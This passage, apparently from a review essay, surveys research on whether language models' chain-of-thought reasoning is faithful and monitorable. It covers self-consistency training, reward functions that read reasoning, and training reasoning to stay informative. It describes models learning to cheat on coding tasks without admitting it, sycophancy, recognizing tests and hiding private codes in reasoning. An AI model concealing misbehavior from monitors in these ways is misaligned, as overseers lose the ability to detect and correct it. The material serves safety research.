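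Four of the measures change the text of the reasoning by cutting it short, planting a mistake, replacing everything with dots, or paraphrasing the beginning. A fifth changes the model by making it unlearn the knowledge in one step of the reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. This takes about 20 minutes per question, compared with a few seconds at most for the text-based measures.

Training for one text-based measure improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons across three small models and two datasets. The measures based on planting mistakes and paraphrasing seemed to conflict, since training for the first lowered scores on the second in 8 of 12 cases. The mistake measure rewards sensitivity to changes in the text, while the paraphrasing measure rewards giving the same answer when only the wording changes.

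Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning measure as the more reliable target. Its advantage is smaller than it appears in their summary, because they left out one poor run when counting its successes but kept the corresponding runs for the other targets. If that run is included, training on the unlearning measure improved the four text-based measures in 36 of 48 cases (75 percent), compared with 67 percent for the text-based targets.

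To find out what had changed, the researchers read the responses whose scores rose most for one model on science questions, which gave 27 distinct cases. In 15, at least two measures rose sharply, often because the reasoning and the answer now agreed. In the other 12, only one measure rose sharply. The main text attributes such gains mostly to less post-hoc rationalization, but the detailed breakdown gives that explanation for only two of the 12, in which the model now compared the options before choosing one. In eight others, the reasoning had become shorter, and in the last two only the wording had changed.

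Better agreement between reasoning and answer was not always an improvement. One question asked which wheel would stop a car fastest, and none of the options had dry brake pads in good condition. Before training, the model reasoned that dry pads were best but chose wet ones. After training, it chose wet pads again, claiming that they have more friction "because water acts as a bonding agent." The reasoning now matched the answer, and the faithfulness score measured by cutting the reasoning short rose from 0.19 to 0.92, but the answer was still wrong and the reasoning was worse. This is a single hand-picked case, but it shows that training for a faithfulness measure can produce the same kind of rationalizing that a consistency reward may encourage.

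### The case for training on self-consistency

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures of language models occur because training scores each response separately. A model that agrees with whatever each user believes may look reasonable in any one conversation. The fault appears only when someone compares the answers it gives to users with different beliefs.

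They propose adding a function *φ* that scores responses to related questions together. For two questions with answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, training would maximize

*J* + *λ* E[*φ*(*q*₁, *a*₁, *q*₂, *a*₂)],

where *J* is an ordinary training objective, E stands for the average over the model's responses, and *λ* sets the weight of consistency. In the simplest version, *φ* is 0 if the two responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't.

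For a chain of thought, the second question, *q*₂, changes the factor that the model described as decisive in its reasoning. If the model recommended walking to the car wash because it was close, *q*₂ moves the car wash 10 kilometers away. If the model still recommends walking, distance wasn't decisive and the score is −1. The score is 0 if the reasoning explains the model's behavior on both questions. Many of the methods above, including Hase and Potts's, fit this pattern.

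Pres and colleagues discuss several objections. The first is that the difficulty has only shifted to specifying which questions are related and how their answers should relate. They reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is easier than writing consistent ones, and that language models can do the judging. This is plausible for yes-or-no answers but less convincing for reasoning, where judges often disagree about what a text implies.

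Another objection is that a model can satisfy *φ* by saying very little, because the judge has nothing to alter when the reasoning names no decisive factor. The proposed remedy is to train for helpfulness at the same time or to keep the model close to its earlier version. A related difficulty is that *φ* doesn't specify whether the reasoning or the answers should change. A model that names an irrelevant factor could become consistent by naming the real one, or by starting to base its answers on the irrelevant one. The essay treats the first, self-description, and the second, self-alignment, as separate goals, so developers would have to control which one the training produces.

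The most serious objections concern safety. Consistent explanations can still be false, and plausible ones easily persuade people. The essay concedes that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", and cites an experiment in which consistency training amplified sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Strong pressure for consistency across many situations might also lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested. The essay argues in response that models that can describe their own behavior should be easier to oversee, and that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive.

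That response depends on faithfulness carrying over from training situations to the ones that matter. The authors hope it will, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow others. The evidence so far is mixed. Hase and Potts found good transfer to unfamiliar cues and datasets, but no transfer between cues and the more general altered questions.

### When the reward can see the reasoning

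Many AI safety researchers want developers not to reward or penalize the reasoning at all. Suppose GRPO samples four responses that all cheat on a coding task, and two admit it in their reasoning. If the reward depends only on the answers, all four get 1, so training favors none of them. If a monitor reads the reasoning and gives 0 to the two that admit cheating, their advantage is −1 and that of the other two is +1. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat without admitting it, and the reasoning looks better because it leaves out the cheating.

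Developers can expose a model's reasoning to the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that did this in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood, an AI safety organization, argues that people therefore have less reason to trust these models' reasoning to reveal an intention to misbehave. It suggests catching such errors by changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

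The post's author guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do. The author suspects that Anthropic's models don't separate thinking strongly from the visible reply, so rewards for the reply also shape the thinking. If so, leaving the reasoning out of the reward calculation only partly protects it from that influence.

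The last row of the table for Qwen3-14B gives the clearest experimental evidence of harm. Rewarding the model for mentioning hints raised these mentions, which evaluators look for, by more than 12 points. But accuracy fell by about 5 points, and the model scored lower than before training on both tests of whether its answer depends on its reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers should nevertheless train reasoning to be informative. Their objective maximizes the mutual information between the reasoning *C* and the output *Y*,

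*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*),

which is the amount by which knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. It needs no labels and doesn't penalize the reasoning for admitting to anything. In three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, this training recovered most or all of the loss. In models without such damage, it helped monitors predict unsafe behavior. The researchers propose it as a separate stage after other training, in addition to keeping direct pressure off the reasoning.

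These results are evidence against the view that any training on reasoning makes it less informative. The effect seems to depend more on what the objective rewards than on whether it involves the reasoning at all. However, reasoning could also have high mutual information with the output if it contained a private code or an early draft of the answer. The improvement in monitoring makes a private code unlikely, but an early draft could produce the same improvement.

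Repairing damaged reasoning is also easier than keeping reasoning informative while the model earns rewards for something a monitor would object to. The code experiment by Jia and colleagues comes closer to the harder case. The table of answers kept earning the full reward, the reward never depended on the reasoning, and with three of the four methods the table usually appeared in the reasoning.
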